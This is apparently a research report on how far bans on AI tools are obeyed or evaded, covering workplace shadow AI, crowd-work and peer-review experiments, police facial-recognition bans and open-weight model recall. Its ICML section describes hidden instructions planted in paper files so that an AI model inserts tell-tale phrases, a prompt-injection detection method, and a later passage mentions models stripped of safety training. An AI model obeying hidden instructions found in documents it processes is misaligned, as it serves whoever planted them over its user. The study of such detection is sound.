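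Netskope's figures suggest an overlap far below 88%. If 62% of AI users have company accounts and 9% use both company and personal accounts, only about 15% of company-account holders also use a personal one. The figure is higher in Europe, where the shares that Help Net Security reports from Netskope add up to 115%, so at least 15% of all users must use both, or about a fifth of those with company accounts.

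Some of this gap must be use on phones and home computers, which Gartner's respondents could report but Netskope could not detect. Gartner may also have counted people who use a personal chatbot only occasionally. The two sources can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Gartner also doesn't report whether the employers had forbidden personal tools, so the 88% doesn't measure how many people disobeyed a ban.

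Even so, the finding is strong evidence that having an official tool doesn't stop employees from using their own. Gartner found that people who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company tools. This may be because personal tools are better, or because the keenest users use everything available.

Quality and connections matter more than whether an approved tool exists. The official who used Claude at home already had an approved tool, but it lacked the connections that made Claude so fast. PagerDuty found similar frustration in business, where 44% of workers said they had used AI tools to get around the limits of approved workplace software (TechRadar, *'Intentionally hide using AI'*). An approved tool without those limits would raise q and weaken the motive to go elsewhere, though it might never win over people who just prefer another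 chatbot.

Whether an approved tool is a remedy also depends on why the employer banned AI. If the employer fears that staff will leak secrets to an outside company, moving them to a managed account with better data protection helps, even if some keep a personal one. But if the employer wants staff to use AI less, an approved tool has the opposite effect. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 93% of Danish workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it and provided company tools and training, more than twice the rate where employers did nothing.

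### Samsung's ban and its reversal

Samsung imposed its ban to protect confidential information. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes one employee who reportedly gave ChatGPT confidential source code while trying to fix a database, and another who reportedly shared an entire meeting with ChatGPT to have it write the minutes. Samsung announced the ban in a memo on 1 May 2023, promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents, and soon clarified that the ban was temporary.

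Samsung's ban lasted about three years in some form. In June 2026 its Device eXperience division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, gave staff access to ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. The division had first tested them with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes a wider rollout of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea.

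It isn't known how many Samsung employees used ChatGPT on their own phones during the ban, so we can't tell from this case whether they obeyed. The case is still an example of a temporary ban lasting long after the first practical solution to the original problem appeared. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, which doesn't train on customers' data by default, in August 2023, less than four months after Samsung's memo. By the time Samsung adopted it, the company's chairman wanted AI in every part of the business, and competitive pressure probably did as much to end the ban as better security.

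Many other employers changed their minds sooner. Humlum and Vestergaard note that restrictions were common when ChatGPT first appeared, but by late 2024 Danish workers were about seven times as likely to have an employer that encouraged chatbots as one that prohibited them. The remaining bans are concentrated in work such as finance and law, where employers have strong reasons to enforce them and staff to be careful. The Danish figures therefore probably make bans look more effective than they would be in an ordinary office.

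## Bans tested by experiment and by checking the work

Most of the evidence on employer bans depends on people admitting that they broke them. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for signs of AI in the work itself. They have done this mainly with paid online tasks and with peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication. Each of these bans covers a single task, which people can do by hand instead. Nobody has to rebuild a system like Maven, so the results show how willing people are to give up AI rather than how hard it is to remove.

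### Asking crowd workers not to use AI

Crowd workers do small online tasks for pay, and many academic studies rely on them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used AI to summarise a scientific abstract.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then tested ways to reduce AI use among crowd workers. On 23 July 2023, they randomly assigned 720 workers on Prolific, a platform for academic research, to nine versions of a similar task. Some workers got no instruction about AI, some were vaguely asked to use their own words, and some were directly asked not to use AI. The researchers also made AI less convenient for some workers in each group by showing the text as an image or disabling copy and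 paste.

To estimate AI use, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries written by people and by AI, much as Bao and colleagues did with scientists' abstracts. The classifier gave each new summary a probability of being AI-written, and the researchers used each group's average probability as their estimate.

| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
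| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On its own, the direct request lowered estimated use from 27.6% to 24.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was clearer across all nine groups, where use averaged 24.4% with no request and 18.6% with a direct one. The indirect request had almost no effect. Each obstacle lowered use by about seven percentage points on average. A direct request combined with an obstacle lowered use to about 16%, still more than half the starting level.

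Veselovsky and colleagues also asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. Stricter checks for impossibly fast work and for bits of ChatGPT's web page left in the answer caught 31 people, but only 11 of them admitted using it. A survey would have missed the other 20. After a direct request not to use ChatGPT, admissions fell by 40%, while estimated use fell by only 24%. The request may have led some people to hide their use instead of stopping, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

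### What detector errors do to the estimates

A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text by mistake. If u is the true share of work done with AI, h is the share of that work the detector catches, and f is the share of human work it wrongly flags, then:

share flagged = u × h + (1 − u) × f

False alarms from an AI detector make a ban look weaker than it is, because the detector can still flag the work of people who obey. Suppose a ban cuts AI use from 30% to 10%, and the detector catches all AI work but also flags a tenth of human work. It will flag 37% of the work before the ban and 19% after it, so a fall of two thirds will look like a fall of about half.

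Veselovsky and colleagues calibrated their classifier to reduce false alarms. In a test of 168 workers three weeks earlier, it had flagged 9% of the summaries by people who had not copied any text, some of them probably wrongly. If any false alarms remained after the calibration, the requests and obstacles worked better than the table suggests.

### Later tests with crowd workers

In the closest follow-up, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin used an opinion survey about drones in July and August 2025. They counted people as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or if their copying and pasting suggested it. On Prolific, they suspected 4 of the 50 people who got no instruction and none of the 50 who were first asked to agree to answer without AI. With only four suspects in the first group, the difference could be due to chance.

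The starting level of 8% was also much lower than the 27.6% that Veselovsky and colleagues had found on the same platform two years earlier, although better AI should have raised it. The task probably explains the difference, since giving an opinion takes less effort than summarizing a 400-word medical text.

On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin suspected 84% of participants of using AI. When they disabled copy and paste, they estimated that at least 27.5% had used it, but the block also removed their main evidence of AI use. Some participants seem to have got around the block, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. Xu and Malkin ran each version as a separate survey, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

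In February 2026 they gave the survey to browser agents, AI programs that fill in web pages for a user. Claude's agent completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the page asked for answers without AI. Completions by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to seven. A written rule can therefore stop some AI use even when the user is willing to break it, if the model follows the rule.

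### The cancer journals' ban

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned AI from peer review at its journals in 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale, who both work for the AACR, ran an AI detector on 29,544 reviewer comments that ten of these journals received from 2021 to 2024.

Detections rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared, then dropped in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban. Evanko and Di Natale describe the drop as more than 50%, but their counts fell from 46 to 34, a drop of 26%. With counts this small, that difference could easily be chance. Detections then rose again. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 a quarter, which is about two and a half times the number just after the ban.

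False alarms hardly affect this estimate. The detector flagged 4 of 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release, and at that rate it would wrongly flag about two of the comments from 2024. Misses matter more, because if the detector caught only half of the comments written with AI, the true share in 2024 was almost 10%. The detector also could not distinguish a reviewer who had AI write everything from one who used it to translate or edit.

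The renewed rise doesn't prove that the ban failed. AI use was growing nearly everywhere in 2024 and might have grown faster among these reviewers without the ban, but Evanko and Di Natale had no similar journals without a ban for comparison. The ban on AI in peer review didn't apply to abstracts, and the detector flagged 23% of those that authors sent to the same journals that year. But authors have more reason than reviewers to want polished English, so comparing the two groups can't show how much the ban achieved.

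### The rule at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides stronger evidence because its organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban. The 2026 conference received more than 24,000 papers and had nearly 18,000 reviewers. Many reviewers were authors who had to review other people's papers to submit their own.

ICML set two rules. The conservative one banned AI at every stage of reviewing, except when it was part of a tool such as a search engine or spelling checker. The permissive one let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers said in advance which rule they preferred, or that they would accept either. ICML warned that reviewers who broke their assigned rule could have their own papers rejected.

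The organisers checked for AI use by hiding instructions in each paper's file, where an AI model would process them but a human reader would not see them. The instructions were to include in the review two phrases, chosen at random from a list of about 170,000. If both phrases appeared, the reviewer had almost certainly given the file to an AI. A person then checked whether the reviewer had instead noticed the hidden text and was mentioning it.

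Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people under the ban. That was about 1% of all reviews, or 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers. The other 108 had no papers rejected because they were not reviewing as a condition of submitting one. Fifty-one reviewers had used AI for more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed them from the conference's reviewing altogether.

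Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), the paper behind the method, reports no false alarms in about 38,000 reviews from another conference when the test used similarly strict settings.

By contrast, the method must often have missed rule-breakers. Most of the leading models the organisers tried followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but the method works only if a reviewer gives the whole file to an AI and pastes in its answer with little editing. It was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so careful rule-breakers could avoid it. The 1.5% is therefore a minimum and mostly reflects careless cases.

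### How many reviewers broke the rule

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also estimated AI use at ICML, through an anonymous survey of reviewers in July and by running samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The two methods gave very different results for reviewers under the ban.

| Method | What it counts | Result under the ban |
|---|---|---|
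| Hidden instructions | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted using AI at any point | 22.5% of 732 reviewers |
| Pangram | Reviews classed as AI-written or mixed, among reviewers assigned at random | 51.8% of about 500 reviews |

The survey figure is probably too low. Kim and colleagues excluded everyone the organisers had caught, and fewer than a tenth of ICML's reviewers took part. Those who did were unusually diligent, with 41% having won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%, but the adjustment can't account for people who lied or who didn't take part because they had broken the ban.

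Pangram's figure could be wrong in either direction. If its false alarm rate was as low here as for the cancer journals, about half of the reviews contained AI text. But the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers, some of which now use AI to rewrite whole sentences, so Pangram may have flagged some reviewers who broke no rule. It also can't detect reviewers who had AI explain a paper and then wrote the review themselves, and about two thirds of the reviewers who used AI said they had used it to understand papers.

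The randomised comparison is more reliable than any of these totals. Among reviewers who would accept either rule and whose papers allowed both, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. Pangram found signs of AI in 51.8% of reviews under the ban and 64.6% under the permissive rule. The ban lowered the share by 12.8 percentage points, or about a fifth.

Detector errors affect this comparison less, because the same detector judged both groups. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of human-written reviews as AI, the ban cut AI use by 23% instead of 20%. But reviewers under the ban had more reason to disguise AI text, and if they succeeded, the real effect was smaller. The permissive rule also limited AI use, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a ban reduces it compared with no restrictions.

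Complying with the ban took reviewers some extra effort but had little effect on the conference. The organisers also moved some papers to the ban at random and accepted 27.0% of them, compared with 26.5% of similar papers under the permissive rule. Reviews under the ban were about 7% shorter. Among reviewers who used AI, 76% said it saved them time. Many reviewers who broke or stretched their rule blamed a heavy reviewing load, and others were unsure where the limits were.

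Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62% said they were following the policy. Others distrusted the tools or wanted to form their own judgement, and would probably have avoided AI even without a ban.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Some people avoid a ban by staying out of situations where it would apply. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, encountered this while measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers took about 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

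METR (2026) reports that, for its second trial, more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another participant completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

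This behaviour shows dependence rather than disobedience, so this report does not count it as leakage. METR had no authority over the developers, who were free to decline the trial or keep a task out of it. The ban applied only to tasks they had submitted, so they could use AI on anything else without breaking a rule. Even the developer who left tasks unfinished did not, as far as METR reports, use AI where it was forbidden.

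The refusals also make it hard to estimate how much time a ban would add. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and two that take two hours each with AI but 20 without. If the developer submits only the first eight, AI will make no difference in the trial. Banning AI for all ten tasks would raise the total from 84 hours to 120, or by 43%.

METR's results probably have this flaw. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both margins of error include zero. METR believes the true gains were larger, because the missing developers and tasks were those AI would have sped up most.

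Some developers may have declined because METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason, which fits what developers told it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But METR changed the pay for everyone, so the trial can't separate the two causes.

A programmer whose employer bans AI has less choice because they can't withhold the work, though they can put it off, do less of it or find another job. METR's trial suggests that some would do one of these things rather than break the rule. ICML's experiment has a similar limitation, because it included only reviewers who had said they would accept the ban. People determined to use AI might have broken it more often.

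### Detection, penalties, obstacles and consent

| Setting | Agreement beforehand | How researchers or organisers checked | Penalty | Change in AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2023 | Workers took a paid task | Classifier | None reported | About a quarter lower after a direct request |
| Prolific survey, 2025 | Researchers asked people to agree | Copying, pasting and admissions | None, since everyone was eligible for pay | From 8% to zero, possibly by chance |
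| AACR journals | Journals set the rule | Detector, in a later study | None reported | 26% fewer detections, then a steep rise |
| ICML 2026 | Most reviewers chose or accepted the ban | Hidden instructions | Rejection of their own papers | About a fifth lower than under the permissive rule |

Random assignment supports the effects of requests and obstacles in the 2023 crowd-work experiment and the effect of ICML's ban compared with its permissive rule. The other differences in the table are only suggestive because the settings differ in too many ways.

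No study in the table varied the penalty or the chance of being caught, so their separate effects are unknown. ICML's ban carried the threat of losing a paper, yet it lowered AI use by no larger a proportion than a request from strangers did in 2023. One reason may be that reviewers ran little risk of being caught. A severe penalty adds little if people think they can easily avoid detection, as with Samsung's threat of dismissal. If about half of the reviews under ICML's ban contained AI text, as Pangram's results suggest, the organisers caught only about 3% of them. On the survey's figures, they caught roughly one in six of the reviewers who broke the rule.

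The results of ICML's hidden-instruction test weakly suggest that the threat of punishment changed some behaviour. The test flagged about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive rule, nearly twice the rate under the ban, although the organisers did not punish anyone for those. The ban may have made people less willing to paste in an AI's answer, or only more careful to edit it first. Reviewers who preferred the permissive rule were also already keener on AI.

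People don't always follow a rule they have agreed to. The reviewers whom Agarwal and colleagues caught using AI had explicitly agreed not to. Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for the ban, and 47% among those who had merely accepted it. But someone who asks for a ban on AI probably uses less of it anyway, so the difference may have nothing to do with consent.

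Under the permissive rule, which allowed some uses of AI, 36.5% of reviewers admitted at least one use that it forbade, such as having AI suggest a paper's weaknesses, compared with the 22.5% who admitted breaking the complete ban. A reviewer who already has the paper open in a chatbot can break the rule by asking one more question. But most reviewers under the permissive rule had wanted to use AI, so they might have broken a complete ban even more often.

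## Use that continues through another organisation

The reviewers and crowd workers who broke a ban used AI themselves. But an order binds only the people or organisations it names, so they can also pass the work to an outside organisation that runs the tool and sends back the result. Chinese developers used this kind of route when they bought access to Claude from resellers. Hegseth's order ruled out one such route by covering contractors as well as the military.

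Whether such use breaks an order depends on the order's wording. If a city only forbids its police to operate a tool, an officer can lawfully get a result from the next town, but if the city also forbids them to use results, the officer is in breach. Some rules forbid officers to ask for a result but let them keep one that arrives unrequested.

The best-documented cases involve police facial recognition. The software compares a photo of a suspect with a database of faces and returns the closest matches, from which a person chooses. Because the photo and the results can be emailed, a department that gives up its own software can still get matches through a single contact elsewhere who has it. By 2024, 21 US cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use of the technology, according to a trade association's count cited in MacMillan's (2024) *Washington Post* investigation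 of the bans. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, council member Ricky Burgess dismissed it as "window dressing" because the city could still get results through the state. Pittsburgh's police say they don't use facial recognition.

### San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition took effect in July 2019. City departments may not use the technology or any information obtained from it. A department that receives such information without asking for it stays within the law if it records having received it in an annual report on surveillance technology.

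In an addendum to its first such report, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) disclosed four requests by two officers. On 20 and 28 May 2020, one officer asked a regional intelligence centre to run searches. The other asked a regional intelligence centre on 17 June 2021 and the police in neighbouring Daly City six days later. No search produced a match. MacMillan counts five searches, probably because the second request covered two crimes. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the police admitted six breaches.

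The first officer may not have known the rule, since the department held its first training on the law in September 2020, fourteen months after it took effect. The second had less excuse, because a January 2021 bulletin had told all staff that it was unlawful to get facial recognition results from outside agencies, with very narrow exceptions. This second officer wanted to identify a stabbing suspect, whom a San Francisco colleague later recognised after ordinary alerts.

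Such alerts may be a way around the ban. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches* (2020) reports that the San Francisco police sent neighbouring agencies a suspect's photo and the regional centre ran it through its software. The police said they had not asked for the search and had identified the man by other means. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that officers commonly relied on alerts to get results they could deny requesting. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Even if Boudin is right, the practice may have been lawful, provided the department logged the results it received and sending a photo to an agency known to run searches does not count as asking for one.

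Austin's council tried to avoid this problem. Its 2020 ban also covers "information obtained" from facial recognition and has no general exception for unrequested results, though the city manager can approve use in cases of imminent danger. MacMillan found that Austin officers still received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb that had a contract with the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The Austin officers asked for a search in writing at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases it was unclear whether they had asked. Using the results of those seven searches might have been lawful in San Francisco, but in Austin using any of the 13 without the city manager's approval was a breach. The Austin police said nobody in the department or the city had authorised the searches.

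Clearview also forbids customers from sharing access with other agencies, and in 2023 it announced limits on exporting results. The Leander officer who ran most of the searches seems to have copied matches into emails even after that. Clearview can close an account, but it has little control over a picture once a customer has seen it.

These numbers are small. San Francisco's police investigate thousands of robberies and assaults a year, so five searches in about three and a half years would mean the ban largely held. But the counts are minimums, because San Francisco's police were reporting on themselves, and MacMillan learned of the Austin searches from public records requests and confidential sources, which would probably miss a search requested by phone. There are also no figures for how often either department used facial recognition before its ban.

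Few consequences followed. Internal affairs and the city's police accountability department investigated the San Francisco requests, but the city did not penalise the police department. A police spokesman would not tell MacMillan whether the department had disciplined anyone. Austin's police said they had begun a review. In July 2024 Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, sued San Francisco, alleging that its police had broken the ban many times (KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans*, 2024).

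San Francisco has since loosened its wider surveillance law, though the facial recognition ban remains. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before the city's legislature acts, as the San Francisco Board of Supervisors explains in a 2026 ordinance. A September 2025 bill, still pending when Bultman wrote *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*, would make it more expensive to sue city departments under the law. The EFF, a digital rights group, considers the right to sue essential because officials rarely have the resources to police one another.

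### New Orleans

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, a month after reporters revealed that its police had been using the technology despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*. In 2022 the council replaced the ban with rules that let police investigating a violent crime send a suspect's picture to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners must agree on any match. The police must report these searches to the council and may not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool". After judges objected, the council dropped a plan to require a judge's approval (The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

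The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that from early 2023 the police also got matches from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. Project NOLA has access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on private property. About 200 of them scan the faces of passers-by for people on a watch list. When the software found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones.

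Project NOLA claims that its facial recognition played a part in at least 34 arrests, but nobody can verify that number. The approved route through Baton Rouge had led to one arrest since October 2022, and investigators complained that it was slow. The earlier condition for evasion was (1 − q) × V > c. Here, q was low because the lawful substitute was much worse, and c was close to zero because the app was free for the city and nobody was checking.

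Jason Williams, the district attorney, argued that the police had not broken the ordinance because a call from Lagarde was no different from a tip by a neighbour who had looked out of the window. The comparison is reasonable for an alert nobody requested, but it doesn't fit a 2024 case in which a detective sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone and asked for help locating him. Lagarde used facial recognition to find a possible name. After the detective checked the name and obtained a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and within days the cameras led police to him. A police sergeant maintained that the detective had asked only for videos.

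The police also left every Project NOLA case out of their reports to the council. At least four of the people arrested were charged only with nonviolent crimes. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), Ryan Calo, a law professor, compared the arrangement to a "shell game". He worried that police could escape legal limits on surveillance by leaving the work to private citizens.

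Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, had the automatic alerts turned off in April 2025, about two months after the *Post* began asking for records. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed suspects' locations to police by phone, text and email. In December, Lagarde told the US radio network NPR that these tips were "unsolicited". He was also still running searches for state and federal agencies, which the city's ordinance doesn't bind.

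Later evidence suggests that officers kept making requests too. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails, obtained by a privacy researcher, that show officers still sending Lagarde photos in November 2025 so that his system could locate suspects. The researcher found no order telling officers to stop and filed a complaint. The department dismissed it, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), presumes that the practice continued into 2026, but the emails end in November.

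The automatic alerts stayed off even after Project NOLA restored officers' remote access to its cameras that autumn, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. So Kirkpatrick's pause held for the app, but officers still got help from the same system by email. Under the 2022 ordinance, those photos should have gone to Baton Rouge, so sending them to Lagarde looks like a breach, however the department describes it.

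The New Orleans council has not decided whether to give the police more freedom to use facial recognition. Two members proposed an ordinance that would have done so, but one of them withdrew it in August 2025 (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). The 2022 rules still applied at the end of 2025.

### Amazon's moratorium

A supplier that withdraws its product binds only itself and its customers, and it decides how to interpret its own promise. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on "police use" of the facial recognition technology in Rekognition, its image analysis service. It extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021 without giving a reason, according to Computer Weekly.

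In January 2024 FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported on an entry in the Justice Department's list of AI projects. The FBI was starting to use Rekognition in Project Tyr to find images containing nudity, weapons or explosives. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon of 2 minds with law enforcement deals*, the FBI had bought the software from a third party not named in the list.

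Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium. It described the moratorium as covering "police departments' use" of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and noted that the service has many other features (WinBuzzer's *FBI Adopts Amazon Rekognition for Image Analysis in Project Tyr*, 2024). Either wording of the moratorium would allow the FBI to search pictures for guns. But the later wording is narrower, because few people would call the FBI a police department, though most would count it as police. FedScoop asked whether the FBI could use the facial recognition features, and neither Amazon nor the Justice Department gave a clear answer.

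There is therefore no good evidence that the FBI project broke the moratorium. A former employee accused Amazon more directly, alleging in a British lawsuit that it had sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon says it has kept its promise (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*). Even if Amazon kept the moratorium fully, police could still use other suppliers, including the one Leander used.

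### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinian civilians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September it announced that it had cut off the Israeli defence ministry's access to some services (SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025)). JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* quotes a statement by Brad Smith, the company's president, that these included "specific cloud storage and AI services".

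By then the unit had apparently moved the calls out of a Dutch data centre. It did so within days of the first article, according to an extract from the *Guardian*'s later report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. Red Hot Cyber's *Microsoft blocks access to cloud services for Israel's Intelligence Unit 8200* reports that the surveillance system now runs on Amazon's cloud, but the sources in the extract described only a plan.

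If the unit did move to Amazon, that was substitution, not leakage, because Microsoft's decision covered only Microsoft's services. The seven weeks between the article and the cut-off gave the unit time to prepare. Anthropic's customers had no such warning in June 2026, when the company withdrew Fable 5 within hours. But Microsoft was judging an accusation against a customer, and cutting off a defence ministry before checking the accusation would also have been risky.

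### Closing the gaps

| Route | Status | What might have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Austin officers asking other agencies for searches | Breach, unless an exception applied | Checks on the agencies that ran the searches |
| Unrequested matches sent to San Francisco police | Lawful if logged | A ban on acting on them |
| New Orleans officers sending photos to Project NOLA | Probable breach | A definition of "use" that includes asking someone else |
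| Project NOLA's searches for state and federal agencies | Outside the city's ordinance | State and federal law |
| The FBI's use of Rekognition | Outside the moratorium as Amazon describes it | A promise that names federal agencies and binds resellers |
| Unit 8200 moving data to another cloud | Outside Microsoft's decision | The same refusal by other providers |

San Francisco and Austin already had rules on receiving results, and officers broke them. The rules still made a difference, because they made the officers' conduct a breach that somebody could investigate instead of a legal loophole. A stricter rule would forbid police from acting even on matches they had not requested, but they might then have to ignore the name of a murder suspect. Mike Sena, who runs the regional centre near San Francisco, told MacMillan that if his analysts found such a lead, "we are not going to just sit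 on it".

A duty on contractors would not have applied to Project NOLA, which had no formal contract with New Orleans. San Francisco's law would probably cover an arrangement like that one. Police there need the city legislature's approval for any agreement, even an oral one, under which an outsider regularly supplies them with surveillance data, although since Proposition E they can begin first and seek approval within a year. State laws can also bind neighbouring forces, though not federal agencies. Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia explicitly bar police from using live facial recognition, according to the *Post*, so a city force there can't lawfully get it from the next town's police.

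San Francisco's reporting duty has the best evidence of any safeguard that it worked, because it led the police to disclose their own breaches. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) calls the law a success because of its annual reports. The police department's list, which runs to February 2023, also contains no requests after June 2021. Training and the two investigations may have deterred officers, or later requests may have gone unrecorded. New Orleans also had a reporting duty, but it failed because the police did not count what they got from Project NOLA.

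An auditor would do better to start with the organisation that runs the searches, since its records should show who asked for each one. Lagarde says he requires a case number for every police request and plans to publish how many he receives from each agency. Comparing a log of requests with the police's reports would have exposed the missing cases in New Orleans long before the *Post* did.

Cloud providers can't audit their customers as easily. Red Hot Cyber reports that Microsoft's investigators examined the company's own business records but not the data the ministry had stored. Companies buy cloud storage partly because the provider promises not to read their data, so a supplier may learn of a forbidden use only from journalists or its own staff. To stop the customer from moving elsewhere, rival providers would need an agreement like the one that seems to have kept Chinese chatbots from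 reading exam papers. Even then, a military with its own data centres could do the work itself.

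## Models that have already been downloaded

Suspending a provider's service has no effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because they can run those copies with freely available software and no connection to the developer. A military with its own data centres therefore doesn't need a provider if it can download the model.

Users also compress the files to fit smaller machines, retrain them for particular jobs and upload the results under new names. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models whose makers had stripped out the safety training. Mirrored copies of such models stay available even after the originals disappear. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025,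 at over three million a month. If OpenAI deleted its official files, it could not find out how many copies were still running.

### What an authority can still reach

The developer can delete the official files, and hosting sites can remove the copies they know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody can recall every existing copy, but removal from sites such as Hugging Face is still "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". A few sites matter a great deal. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications it studied mention Ollama, a tool for running models locally, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

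Commercial hosts are easier to control than individual users. Fireworks and Together, for example, run open-weight models on their own servers and charge customers for access. They can switch off a specific model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An order to them would cut off everyone who uses the model through their servers, but not people who run it themselves or use a host in another country.

Authorities can also forbid businesses to run a model. A bank is audited and could lose its licence, so it would probably obey for the same reasons that military contractors dropped Claude. Updates give much less control, because a developer can stop publishing them but can't make anyone replace a dangerous version with a safer one.

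Compliance is difficult to check because there is no central record of use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect methods, such as monitoring publicly hosted copies and studying abuse of similar models that run on the developer's servers. Developers can also embed identifying signals in a model, but these are harder to preserve once others can alter the files.

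### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 15 or 16 April 2024 (sources differ), a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. In an apology on 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and was quickly completing the test.

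By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports. The commercial host OctoAI, which had just launched the large version, kept its copy running and published its own results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Two years later, in April 2026, another host, DeepInfra, still offered the smallest version on its *WizardLM-2-7B* page.

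Microsoft withdrew its own copy, but no account of the episode mentions an instruction to users or hosts to delete theirs. The withdrawal failed to contain the model, but that doesn't show whether people would obey an order to delete it. Microsoft had also discovered a missing test rather than a dangerous result, so people had less reason to hurry.

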